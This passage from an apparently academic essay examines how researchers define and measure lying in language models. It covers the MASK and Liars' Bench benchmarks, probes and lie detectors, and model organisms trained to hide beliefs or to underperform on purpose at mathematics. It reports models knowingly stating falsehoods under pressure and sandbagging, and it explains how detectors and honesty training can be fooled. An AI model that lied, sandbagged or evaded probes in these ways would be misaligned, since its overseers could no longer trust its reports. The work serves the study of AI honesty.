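The persona-trained model defended 64.9% of the claims that were true both in the character's time and today, but only 0.5% of plain falsehoods, so its weak defence wasn't just modesty. It also often withdrew an outdated belief while still speaking as the character. The amount of training doesn't explain the gap between persona fine-tuning and emergent misalignment either. When the researchers trained a model on 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace, the same number used for the misaligned model, it defended 3.3% of its claims, compared with 45.8% for the misaligned model.

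The order of the other two methods is less certain. Emergent misalignment ranks ahead of Open Character Training on the probe and the reasoning test, but behind it on the challenge test. The challenge results had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across characters, and the order was reversed on Qwen, at 43% for emergent misalignment and 41.6% for character training, so it is safer to call the challenge test a tie.

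The three figures for the probe also measure different things. The 0.05 is a lift. The 0.124 is how much further outdated beliefs moved towards truth than plain falsehoods did at layer 30 of the network. At layer 56, where the researchers had better evidence that their probe worked on text in chat format, this gap was 0.201, while for persona fine-tuning it was within 0.04 of zero. The 0.28 is also a lift, but on statements that deny historical atrocities or praise their perpetrators, whereas the misaligned model's 56% covers 390 statements of 13 kinds, including ones about ordinary facts. The model defended many falsehoods about ordinary facts too, although the probe's readings barely moved on them, so some of its apparent conviction must be a general reluctance to back down.

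System prompts and in-context learning also lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, but less for outdated beliefs than for plain falsehoods. Part of this effect did not depend on the particular character, because biographical facts about other people had a similar, weaker effect on Llama. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play is shallow, that character training begins to change what the model represents as true, and that emergent misalignment changes it more broadly.

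### How the three accounts read the results

A dispositionalist would give most weight to the two tests of behaviour. Someone who believes in the aether doesn't usually drop the idea at the first mild doubt, and draws conclusions from it more than a third of the time, so the persona-trained model speaks like a believer but lacks a believer's other dispositions. After Open Character Training, the model is much closer to believing, but the researchers tested it with the character's system prompt in place. Without results from conversations that lack the prompt, it is hard to say whether the model holds the belief in general or only in that role. For the misaligned model, the dispositionalist would discount some of the defence as stubbornness and rely more on the model's reasoning.

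A representationalist would start with the probe, which suggests almost no change of belief after persona fine-tuning, a partial change after character training and probably a larger one after emergent misalignment. But the size of the change depends on how it is measured. Open Character Training rotated the direction that represents truth in Llama, so the researchers fitted a new probe to each trained model, which gave the gap of 0.201. The original probe gave 0.04, and the original direction gave 0.39 after they recalculated the averages for true and false statements. All three gaps are positive, which is good reason to think that something changed, but the exact figure means little.

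The change in probe scores may not reflect a change in belief. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe could be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is, and outdated beliefs tend to sound plausible. They reply that the direction separating outdated beliefs from plain falsehoods is almost unrelated to the truth direction, so the probe isn't simply detecting what the character would say. They add that its scores helped to predict behaviour. Among persona-trained models, the defence rate was about 27% for statements scoring one standard deviation above the average and about 7% for those scoring one below.

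That connection is real but weak, and a measure of plausibility might show it too. von Klinski and colleagues raise another doubt, that the statements appeared in the user's message, so the probe was not reading claims the model had chosen to make. Placing the statements in the model's own reply didn't significantly change the results, but the model still hadn't chosen them. The missing experiment is to alter the state the probe detects and see whether the model stops reasoning from the outdated belief.

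An interpretivist would look for the beliefs and goals that make sense of all the results together. For the persona-trained model, the best interpretation is that it accepts modern science and wants to stay in character, which explains why it says the aether exists and then retracts the claim while still speaking as Darwin. After Open Character Training, interpreting the model as believing in the aether predicts most of its behaviour. The misaligned model is harder to interpret. A false belief explains its reasoning about atrocities well, but its defence of random errors needs another explanation, perhaps a desire to be consistent with what it has already said.

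On all three accounts, persona fine-tuning produced little belief. The accounts differ most on character training, which changed the model's behaviour a great deal but the probe's readings only modestly. A dispositionalist can call the model a near-believer on that evidence, while a representationalist needs better evidence about the model's internal state before deciding.

### Defining lies by the default assistant's beliefs

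Von Klinski and colleagues judge every character's statements by the default assistant's beliefs. One of their characters, an astronomer who follows Ptolemy, denies that the Earth goes round the Sun. By their definition, both he and Aristotle are lying.

They choose this definition for safety. In long conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, models can drift into other characters that give harmful advice. These users haven't asked for role-play, and the new character's sincerity doesn't help them. The definition is also practical because a researcher can question the default assistant separately. An improvised character often has no beliefs beyond the ones it expresses, so it would almost always count as honest if judged by its own beliefs.

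The results from Sturgeon and colleagues provide some further support, since a model's representation of the truth changes little when only a prompt or light fine-tuning makes it play a character. The verdict on the aether is then the same for the trained network and the default assistant, and the verdict on the Earth's motion probably is too, so a developer doesn't have to choose between the network and the assistant.

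The definition causes the most trouble in fiction. Another of von Klinski and colleagues' characters is a loyal Party member from the Britain of George Orwell's *1984*. One question is whether British law permits only one political party. "Yes" is the right answer for anyone writing a scene in the novel's world, but under the definition it is a lie. A developer who penalised such answers would get a model that can't write a convincing villain, rehearse a negotiation or explain an old theory in the voice of someone who held it. Marks and colleagues make a related point about training with the example of a child, who learns to be a bully when praised for bullying but learns acting when praised for playing a bully in the school play.

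The definition therefore needs a further condition, that the model is asserting the statement. An actor who plays Aristotle doesn't assert Aristotle's astronomy, and neither does the assistant when a user has asked it to play Aristotle and understands the reply as a performance. But if the user then asks, for a school essay, whether the Earth really moves, an answer in Aristotle's voice is no longer just part of the performance. This condition also lets the developer explain why the assistant counts as the speaker. The assistant took on the role, and the user relies on it to step out of the role when something real depends on the answer.

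Models can often step out of a role when asked directly. *The Assistant Axis (2026)* reports that Llama 3.3 70B readily takes on a human role but seems to know that it is playing one when asked. In the role of an engineer, for example, it replied that it was a large language model as well as an engineer. But a model in a similar role denied being a language model after researchers altered its activations to push it away from the Assistant. The exception for acting shouldn't cover that denial, since a user who tried to step outside the fiction would still get an answer in character.

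A harder problem arises when training changes the default assistant itself. Suppose a model, after emergent misalignment, consistently denied an atrocity in ordinary conversations, with nothing to gain. By von Klinski and colleagues' definition, the denial would match the assistant's belief, so it would not be a lie. That classification is correct, but the model would still be spreading a falsehood. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid such cases by keeping only questions that the assistant answers correctly. A developer who did the same when applying the definition to a newly trained model would hide the damage, so the developer also has to check the assistant's answers against the facts.

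## What honesty benchmarks assume about belief

A model that sincerely denied an atrocity should fail a test of accuracy but pass a test of honesty. Some well-known benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models, cannot separate accuracy from honesty. To separate them, researchers have to find out what a model believes, and their method commits them to a view of what belief is.

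### Truthfulness without belief

In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a benchmark for how often models repeat falsehoods that many people believe. It compares what a model states with the facts but does not measure what the model believes, so a model that repeats a popular myth gets the same score whether it believes the myth or knows it is false.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) object that developers often present scores on tests such as TruthfulQA as measures of honesty. They point out that TruthfulQA scores first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more misconceptions, and then rose as models grew larger still. Both changes could have happened without any change in how willing the models were to say what they believed.

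### How MASK works

Ren and colleagues built MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) from 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. They keep the other 500 private to detect whether a developer has tuned a model to the public ones. Scale Labs ranks models on the private set.

Each example is about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the poverty rate in the United States was above 5% in 2020. (It was 11.4%.) The test has four steps:

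1. The researchers give the model a pressure prompt, a situation in which a false statement would serve some purpose. The reply supplies S.
2. In separate conversations, they ask the model about the same proposition three times without any pressure. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions about related details. These replies supply B.
3. Another language model, the judge, reads every reply and records which answer it commits to. "Some people say" doesn't count as a commitment.
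4. A program compares S with B to measure honesty, and B with T to measure accuracy.

Suppose a pressure prompt makes the model the press officer of a politician who boasts of having ended poverty, and a journalist asks whether the poverty rate was below 5%. If the model says it was, but consistently says in neutral conversations that the rate was above 5%, MASK classifies the answer as a lie. If the model avoids the journalist's question, MASK classifies the response as an evasion. If the model's neutral answers conflict, or it doesn't know the rate, MASK classifies it as having no belief.

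The indirect questions make a guess less likely to pass as a belief. A model that answered yes-or-no questions at random would give three matching answers a quarter of the time, but five consistent answers only one-sixteenth of the time. Questions about numbers have no indirect counterparts, so a model that always repeats the same unfounded figure counts as believing it.

Ren and colleagues had people write the pressure prompts because language models wrote poor, repetitive ones. They left out obvious fiction, as well as phrases that might change what a model believes, such as "new evidence suggests". Their definition of lying requires the speaker to intend that the listener accept the statement as true, but they don't test for this intention. Instead, they rely on having chosen situations in which a false statement could plausibly deceive someone.

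The automatic judge also makes mistakes. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts on lying agreed with the judge's 86.4% of the time.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, ten leading models lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of MASK's examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). To check MASK's verdicts, Ren and colleagues followed GPT-4o's replies with a question, meant to take it out of its role, about whether what it had just said was true. Excluding evasions, its answers agreed with the verdicts 83.6% of the time.

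Those models are now old, and newer ones score much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of results that Anthropic published in April 2026, gives honesty rates of 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

The improvement has not been steady. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower honesty rate than for any Claude model released since Mythos Preview. When the system prompt steered it that way, the model wrote that the Moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, it recognised that these claims were false but went along with the request, partly because it considered them "low-harm". This is better evidence of lying than a mismatch between two conversations, because the model acknowledged the truth while preparing the false statement.

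xAI's figures have changed even more. In 2025 the company's own rule was that a model should be dishonest on fewer than half of MASK examples. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that the company then released Grok Code Fast 1, which was dishonest on 71.9%. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 reports 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. Part of the drop from 2025 may be real, because xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that the company had begun training its models to be honest. But the 2026 figures come from a revised version, MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. The figures therefore don't show that Grok 4.6, at 1.90%, is more honest than Mythos Preview, which contradicted its beliefs on 4.6% of examples under a different grading method.

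### Which account of belief MASK uses

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives to factual questions when it is under no direct pressure to lie, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. This definition is dispositional because it identifies belief with how the model is disposed to answer, but it covers much less than Schwitzgebel's cluster of dispositions, which includes what a believer infers and does. Ren and colleagues refer to this wider role when they say that a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also send a traveller there when asked for directions to the capital. But their test consists only of questions, so it would not detect a model that named Paris as the capital and then sent the traveller somewhere else.

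The definition also favors what a model says in neutral contexts. A model that says one thing to a neutral questioner and another as a press officer has two dispositions, and MASK counts only the first as the model's belief. A dispositionalist can defend this by treating the pressure as a motive for the false statement, so that the statement doesn't count against the belief. In the same way, Joe can believe he has beer and deny it because he is too stingy to share.

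This defence works only if the pressure causes the false statement. As with the Great Wall brochures, the researchers could check this by reversing the incentive, for example by having the press officer work for a charity that wants people to know how common poverty is.

Neutral answers can also be dishonest. If training has taught a model to hide a fact from everyone, it will give the same false answer to the neutral questions as it gives under pressure. MASK would then record the false answer as the model's belief and classify the model as honest but inaccurate. A high score is therefore evidence that a model's answers don't change under pressure, but it doesn't show that the neutral answers were sincere.

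Ren and colleagues defend the idea that models have beliefs at all by citing evidence about internal representations: Othello-GPT's record of the board, Llama 2 models' structured representations of time and space, and experiments that edited facts in models, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. This evidence makes it more plausible that some models have beliefs. It doesn't show that a model's neutral answer about poverty expresses such a representation, and MASK doesn't test for one. A representationalist should therefore treat the neutral answers as evidence of B, whereas the paper defines B as those answers.

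Another part of the paper is closer to interpretivism. Ren and colleagues had models choose between outcomes, some honest (returning a lost wallet) and some dishonest (falsifying a financial report). They used these choices to estimate how much each model valued honesty. Models that valued it more lied less often on MASK. An interpretivist would welcome this result because it explains the lies in terms of both belief and desire. But the result concerns each model's average behaviour, so it can't show which false statements were lies.

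### Beliefs that come from the prompt

In one of MASK's six kinds of scenario, the system prompt privately gives the model some facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. MASK doesn't use neutral questions for these scenarios and assumes that the model believes the facts it was given. For example, the prompt for the agent who guards documents beneath the White House mentions an incident at the facility, and the president asks whether the documents are secure.

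Smith and colleagues doubt that models believe such prompts. When they gave this one to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it replied as if writing fiction, describing how it snapped to attention and how steady its voice was before assuring the president that everything was safe. They also asked Gemini what job the person who wrote each prompt probably had. It often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for MASK prompts, but rarely for prompts from real users. Asking this may have led Gemini to consider whether the prompts were realistic, but it had narrated its reply to the president without being asked any such question.

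If Gemini never believed that it was guarding documents, its assurance contradicts the story in the prompt but none of its own beliefs. The poverty example doesn't have this problem, because the model learned the poverty rate in training. A developer who uses MASK to study beliefs should therefore report the two kinds of example separately.

### The honesty score and missing beliefs

Ren and colleagues calculate the honesty score by subtracting the share of lies from 1. If L is the number of lies and N the number of examples, then

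$$\text{honesty score} = 1 - \frac{L}{N}.$$

Evasions and missing beliefs therefore count in a model's favour. Take two invented models and 100 examples, with no evasions. Model A has a belief about every example, lies on 40 and is honest on 60. Model B has a belief about only 50, lies on 20 and is honest on 30. If U is the number of examples on which a model has no belief, the share of its beliefs that it lies about is L/(N − U):

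| | Lies (L) | Honest | No belief (U) | Honesty score | Lies where it has a belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Model B | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80% | 20/50 = 40% |

Model B scores 20 points higher although it is just as likely to contradict a belief when it has one. A developer could raise a model's score by making its neutral answers less consistent.

The problem affects real results. The model that lied least in the full results of Ren and colleagues was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model whose beliefs were accurate on only 23% of the examples. Their published figures allow a rough correction. If we count only the examples on which a model had a belief and made a clear statement, we can calculate what share of those statements were lies:

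| Model | Honest | Lies | Evasion or no belief | Honesty score | Lies among clear statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 82% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the best honesty score of the four models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet does better in the last column. That column is also flawed because it ignores evasions, and a model that declines to answer has at least avoided lying.

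Ren and colleagues saw the problem and offered an alternative measure that leaves out the examples on which a model has no belief but keeps the evasions. This measure weakened the link between more computing power and less honesty but didn't eliminate it. They also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the examples in a single run and on 63.0% at least once in ten runs. When they combined this stricter count with the alternative measure, they found no correlation between honesty and computing power. The claim that larger models were less honest in 2025 therefore depends a good deal on how one measures honesty.

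The alternative measure is fairer, but it compares models on different questions. If Model B has beliefs only about simple facts, and models lie less readily about simple facts, its 40% isn't equivalent to Model A's. One remedy is to compare the models only on the 50 examples that both have beliefs about.

The accounts of belief also disagree about which examples to leave out. When a model's neutral answers conflict, the alternative measure drops the example. A representationalist would keep it if a stable internal state lay behind the unstable answers, and an interpretivist would keep it if a belief and a goal together explained the conflict. A press officer who confidently states a figure without any belief about it isn't being honest, so a developer should report similar statements by a model separately rather than drop them or count them as successes.

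### Performances and ghostwriting

MASK-Rectified changes which statements count as the model's own, which is sensible when the user has asked for role-play. But xAI's rule depends on whether the model is aware that it is role-playing, while deception depends on what the reader knows. If a company secretly instructs its model to play a conspiracy theorist, the model knows that it is performing but the customer doesn't, so the exception shouldn't cover that case. When Claude Mythos 5.1 gave its Moon-landing replies, its reasoning made clear that it knew the claim was false. Anthropic counted such replies as failures, but a grader who looked only for awareness of the role might have excused some of them.

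In some MASK examples, the user asks the model to write text for other people to use, such as disinformation or the rest of a draft that already contains falsehoods. Someone who ghostwrites a false press release helps a client deceive the public, but the client asserts what the release says. Similarly, a model that agrees to such a request helps with deception but doesn't mislead the user who made it. Developers have good reason to measure this behaviour, but a model could be willing to ghostwrite falsehoods and still never lie to its users, so a single rate for both behaviours can mislead.

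### Lies that researchers prompt or train

Kieron Kretschmar and three co-authors built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test lie detectors. Their definition of a lie doesn't require an intent to deceive. The benchmark includes lies that models tell because of a prompt and lies that researchers trained them to tell. In one setting, a model fine-tuned to assume that its user is male denies knowing the user's gender. In another, a model does badly on yes-or-no questions when the prompt contains one of a group of related phrases.

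In another version of the benchmark's test, a user says that the correct answer to a question about a virus will help build a weapon. A model counts as lying if it answers correctly when the question is phrased harmlessly but wrongly when the user mentions the weapon. As in MASK, the model's belief is inferred from its behavior in a different context, so the approach is dispositional.

This approach depends on knowing which answer is correct. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had a model with no safety restrictions check the questions, which come from an existing set on dangerous knowledge. It classified 20% as having the wrong answer marked as correct, 8% as ambiguous or having more than one correct answer, and 2% as having no correct answer. A similar check of replies from Llama 3.3 70B found fault with the marked answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest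 replies. The checker may also be wrong, but spot checks by hand found a comparably high rate of errors. Some of the supposed lies may therefore be correct answers that a faulty answer key marks as false.

### Testing for deception without pressure

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that a model's answer to a neutral prompt is honest. They look for deception in answers to ordinary logic puzzles, using prompts that don't reward a false answer. Each puzzle lists who can contact whom and asks whether one person can reach another. In one example, Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice. Lucy can't reach Alice because the list doesn't include Brandon being able to contact Anna.

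The missing link is hard to spot among 40 or 80 names in random order, so after the model answers, Wu and colleagues ask about a shorter part of the chain that contains the same gap. They treat the answer to this easier question as the model's belief and the answer to the harder one as what it chose to say. They draw on the idea from psychology that people are more likely to reveal what they believe when a question demands little thought.

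They calculate two scores. The behaviour score, δ, is the probability that the model gets the hard question wrong and the easy one right. The intention score, ρ, compares how often the model is right about complete chains, where the answer is yes, with how often it is right about broken ones, where the answer is no:

$$\delta = \Pr(\text{hard wrong and easy right}), \qquad \rho = \log \frac{\Pr(\text{yes} \mid \text{complete chain})}{\Pr(\text{no} \mid \text{broken chain})}.$$

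Wu and colleagues also ask each question in reverse ("is it true that Lucy cannot contact Alice?") and average the results, so that a bias toward answering "yes" cancels out. A ρ near 0 means that the model favors neither inventing links nor overlooking them. They take high values of both scores as strong evidence of deception, because the model then seems to know the truth and its errors seem to serve a hidden goal.

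In tests of 16 models, now old, both scores generally rose as the puzzles got harder. At every puzzle length, o3-mini tended to deny connections that existed, while the other three models discussed in detail tended to invent ones that didn't.

An ordinary mistake can produce the same results. Suppose a model working through 40 names tends to assume that the chain is complete. It answers correctly for 96% of the complete chains and 48% of the broken ones, so ρ is ln(0.96/0.48), or about 0.69. It gets the other 52% of the broken chains wrong, but when the question is shorter, it notices the gap in three-quarters of those cases, so δ is 0.52 × 0.75 = 0.39. Both scores are high, even though the model has no hidden goal and has never said anything it believed to be false.

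Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone proves deception, but here the same bad habit raises both. One of their experiments fits this explanation. They told two models that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed, which gives a model that tends to please users a reason to lie. The intention score moved towards inventing links, but the behaviour score barely changed. They conclude that the behaviour score depends mainly on the length of the puzzle, as one would expect if it measured how easily a model loses track of the puzzle.

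Their approach comes closest to interpretivism, because they infer a belief and a goal together from a pattern of answers. But an interpretivist also has to compare this explanation with others, most obviously limited ability. The puzzles require a one-word answer, so a useful test would be to let the model reason at length before it answers the hard question. If the false answers then disappeared, they were probably mistakes.

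The four tests rely on different substitutes for B:

| Test | What stands for the model's belief | Account it assumes | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Nothing, since it compares S with T | None | Lies and sincere mistakes get the same score |
| MASK | Consistent neutral answers, or facts in the prompt | Dispositionalism, with neutral contexts privileged | The pressure prompt may change the belief, or the neutral answer may be false |
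| Liars' Bench | What the model says or does in another context | Dispositionalism, with belief in any context sufficient | The model may not use the belief when it makes the false statement |
| Wu and colleagues' puzzles | The answer to an easier question, combined with an inferred goal | Closest to interpretivism | Limited ability can look like deception |

None of these benchmarks is representationalist, because none uses the model's internal states to determine what the model believes. Researchers do examine internal states when they build probes to detect lies, but they then use benchmarks like these to check whether the probes work.

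### The circularity of verifying a belief

To evaluate a lie detector, researchers need examples of lies, and to label a statement as a lie they have to show that the model believes the opposite. If the model is hiding that belief, showing that it holds the belief is already a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues conclude that researchers can test detectors only on lies that some other method has already caught. A new detector might therefore do well on the test and still miss every lie that the other method missed.

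They distinguish three kinds of evidence that researchers can use:

- **Behavioural evidence** comes from what a model says or does, such as stating the belief in another conversation or acting on it during a task. Researchers have to avoid changing the belief as they look for it. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably does no harm, but starting it with part of the answer might.
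- **Internal evidence** comes from the model's activations. In principle it could reveal a belief that never shows in behaviour, but current methods rarely provide reliable evidence of this kind.
- **Instillation evidence** comes from how the model acquired the belief, for example from training texts or the system prompt. It is more convincing when the claim is plausible, since a model may not believe an implausible one.

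A dispositionalist or an interpretivist would rely mainly on behavioural evidence, and a representationalist would want internal evidence as well. Instillation evidence is a reason to expect a belief, just as a pupil's attendance at a lesson is a reason to expect that she knows what the teacher said. It isn't tied to any of the three accounts. MASK relies on it for the supposed facts about what is beneath the White House, where the claim is implausible and this kind of evidence is weakest.

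Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a behaviour such as lying. In most families, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The models may have learned conditioned responses instead, and the creators of one family say that its models probably don't think of themselves as deliberately underperforming. A detector that finds no lies in such a model may therefore be correct.

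### Thirteen models with hidden beliefs

To get better examples, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms of their own, of seven types, using two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. One type made up academic citations when users asked about AI safety, another deliberately did badly at mathematics in English but not in other languages, a third assumed that every user was female, and a fourth assumed that every user was male. All 13 models stated the hidden belief or behaviour in their written reasoning, then denied it in the reply.

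To train them, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and collected replies from a model given that prompt. Another model lightly edited these replies. The researchers then trained the original model on the edited replies without the prompt, so that it learned to behave as if the prompt were there.

When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model that took its user to be female reasoned that the user was a woman and chose the feminine form, "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, and replied that it had no information. The translation is evidence for the belief independent of the denial, and it comes from the model's behavior rather than from a statement about the user.

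The models' reasoning is weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because the researchers had trained the models to write it. They therefore tested whether the beliefs affected behaviour on new kinds of question. The models built on the older Qwen acted on the assumed gender in 60% of cases, and those built on the newer Qwen in 78%. The corresponding male version in Liars' Bench did so in 49%. The models that underperformed at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as job-interview puzzles. Even a model with a firm belief wouldn't score 100% on such tests, since many questions can be answered well without that belief.

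Cooney and colleagues then tried four lie detectors. Three were classifiers that they trained separately for each model:

- The Apollo probe reads the model's activations during the reply itself.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads them as the model answers the question "did you lie?".
- The unrelated-questions classifier looks at how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie.

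They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest replies that it clears. A detector that guesses scores 0.5. These are the median scores for lies that a prompt told the model to tell and for lies by the trained models:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies | AUROC on trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
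| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The last column is less discouraging. The Apollo probe scored a lie higher than an honest reply about three times out of four, but its threshold for flagging lies, set so that it would flag 1% of ordinary replies, didn't carry over to the trained models. Even so, an AUROC of 0.75 is far too low to state with confidence what a particular model believes.

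The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers produced the same denials about gender with a prompt instead of training, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were still close to chance, so they don't work on this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted denials, so its poor result on the trained models probably comes from the training. Training may have hidden the signal the probe relies on, or it may have weakened that signal by making the denial more like a habit.

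The fourth detector was a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read each model's reasoning and reply and judged whether the model had lied. It scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had trained the 13 models to state their hidden beliefs in their reasoning and had removed examples in which they didn't, so the judge was reading the same text that had qualified the examples as lies. In the tests with prompted lies, the same judge scored only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before replying. The 0.82 is therefore evidence that a judge can catch a model that writes down its lie, but it is weak evidence that a judge can catch a model that doesn't.

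Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors could still be useful as one tool among several, but that no detector can support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal". One difficulty is that researchers can't show that a detector is good enough without knowing what the models believe.

### Whether the belief must be active during the lie

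Researchers also disagree about whether a model that lies must hold the opposite belief in the same context. According to Cooney and colleagues, Liars' Bench counts a false statement as a lie if the model holds the opposite belief in any context. Their own definition is stricter and requires the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies.

Chalmers's distinction between standing beliefs and active judgements helps explain the dispute. A model that correctly answers a multiple-choice question about viruses in neutral conversations has a standing belief about the answer. Suppose it answers wrongly when the user mentions a weapon. The looser definition counts this as a lie because of the standing belief, but the stricter one also requires researchers to show that the model knew the right answer at that moment and didn't just produce a wrong letter in reaction to the word "weapon".

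The looser definition is easier to apply and covers more of the statements that mislead people. A false answer misleads a user just as much when the model has temporarily lost access to the true one. But the definition has trouble with fragmentation. If a woman forgets that she accepted a dinner invitation for Friday and tells a friend she has no plans that day, she isn't lying, even though she would remember the invitation if someone mentioned the host.

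The stricter definition fits her case, provided that an "active" belief doesn't have to be a conscious one. An experienced liar can give a false alibi without thinking about where he really was. It is a lie because he can still use the truth, for instance to avoid mentioning a street where a camera would have recorded him. The belief should therefore count as active if it is available to the speaker and helps to explain the false statement. Dispositionalists and interpretivists can accept this test, while a representationalist would also require an internal state that carries the belief and guides what the speaker says.

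How to interpret a detector's failure depends on the definition used. Liars' Bench reports that detectors were close to chance in many of its settings. If a standing belief is enough for a lie, the detectors missed many lies. If the belief has to be active, some of the statements they missed may not have been lies, and the activations may have contained nothing for the detectors to find.

MASK's main procedure uses the looser definition, since its neutral questions come from other conversations. The follow-up questions to GPT-4o come closer to the stricter one, because they immediately follow the suspected lie. But they still rely on the model's reports about itself, which can be wrong. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, without any special training, confessed to hidden behaviours it didn't have on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. The way a model carries out a task would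 be better evidence than a confession. If the press officer tells a journalist that poverty was below 5%, but in the same conversation uses the true figure of 11.4% to work out how many families will need food aid, its statement to the journalist is a lie on either definition.

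## What honesty training changes

If a model lies to journalists about the poverty rate, its developer may try to train it to stop. Suppose she rewards it whenever its statement under pressure (S) matches its neutral answer, which she takes to be its belief (B). Training adjusts the weights that produce both answers, so the model can earn the reward by changing either one.

### Two routes to a higher honesty score

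Take 100 yes-or-no questions. Before training, all of the model's neutral answers are true, and 60 of its statements under pressure match them. Training could then have either of these effects:

| | Statements that match the neutral answer | True neutral answers | True statements under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Training corrects 30 statements | 90 | 100 | 90 |
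| Training makes 30 neutral answers false | 90 | 70 | 60 |

The honesty score rises from 60 to 90 whether training corrects the model's statements under pressure or makes its neutral answers false. In the second case, the model still tells 40 falsehoods under pressure, and it now also misinforms people who ask without pressure. The developer can distinguish the two cases by measuring accuracy, which stays at 100 in the first and falls to 70 in the second.

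She has to know the right answers to measure accuracy. On questions that nobody can answer, she sees only that the number of matches has risen to 90. She could compare the neutral answers before and after training, since 30 of them change on one route and none on the other. But without knowing the truth, she can't tell whether a changed answer is better or worse. The model may have learned something, or stopped hiding a fact that it used to deny to everyone.

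However it is designed, a reward can't depend directly on something the developers can't observe. Friedl and colleagues call a variable latent for someone who can't observe it directly. In their example, developers train a model to answer questions about the weather, with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. They can reward the model for reporting the temperature correctly, but the reward can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining, even if the model could work that out from the other measurements. Sharing all the model's data with the developers may not help either. For example, a drone might locate objects using laser readings that its operators also receive but can't interpret.

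Developers can hope that a model trained to be honest on questions they can check will also be honest on those they can't. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested techniques for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision, including some that generalise from easy tasks to hard ones. None performed reliably well on the study's three challenges.

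### What a trainer would aim at

A developer's target in honesty training depends on the account of belief. The sales assistant tells customers a dangerous drug is safe but leaves it out of treatment plans. A dispositionalist would want its dispositions to be unified, so that it calls the drug dangerous, plans accordingly and infers that patients need a warning, whatever its incentives.

One such method is consistency training, which teaches a model to answer a question the same way with or without a misleading cue, such as a user's mistaken opinion. According to the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, Google researchers used it to raise the share of answers that resisted such cues from about 73% to about 90%, with no loss of accuracy. Another version trained the model's activations to be similar with and without the cue, and worked about as well against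 flattery. Training only the answers pushed the two sets of activations further apart. A dispositionalist could say that both models had made the same progress, while a representationalist would want to know whether the activations that changed included the state that carries the belief.

The dispositional aim typically fails when training makes the model consistent around a falsehood. For example, the assistant might start putting the drug into treatment plans, so that its plans match its words. The developer can guard against this by recording the neutral answers before training and using them as fixed targets, provided those answers were sincere. Training may also make the model consistent only in the contexts it covers. In another experiment from the same newsletter, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became harmful in other ways. After ordinary safety training, it behaved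 well in chat-like tests but kept up to 70% of its earlier misbehaviour on agentic tasks.

A representationalist would train the assistant's statements to follow an internal state. If a probe shows that the assistant represents the drug as dangerous, the developer rewards it for saying so. Ren and colleagues give this approach some support, finding that simple interventions on a model's representations can improve honesty. However, the reward depends on the probe's reading, not the state itself. Training typically fails when the model learns to produce the right reading, either by wording its lies so that the probe misses them or by changing the activations the probe reads.

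An interpretivist would want anyone who reads the assistant's replies, plans and explanations to be able to work out easily what it believes and wants. The typical failure is conduct that readers easily misinterpret. An assistant trained to satisfy the person who reads its notes might write as if it believed the drug was safe and wanted customers to be well informed. That interpretation could fit everything the developer had seen and fail only on tests she never ran.

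### How deeply training can implant a belief

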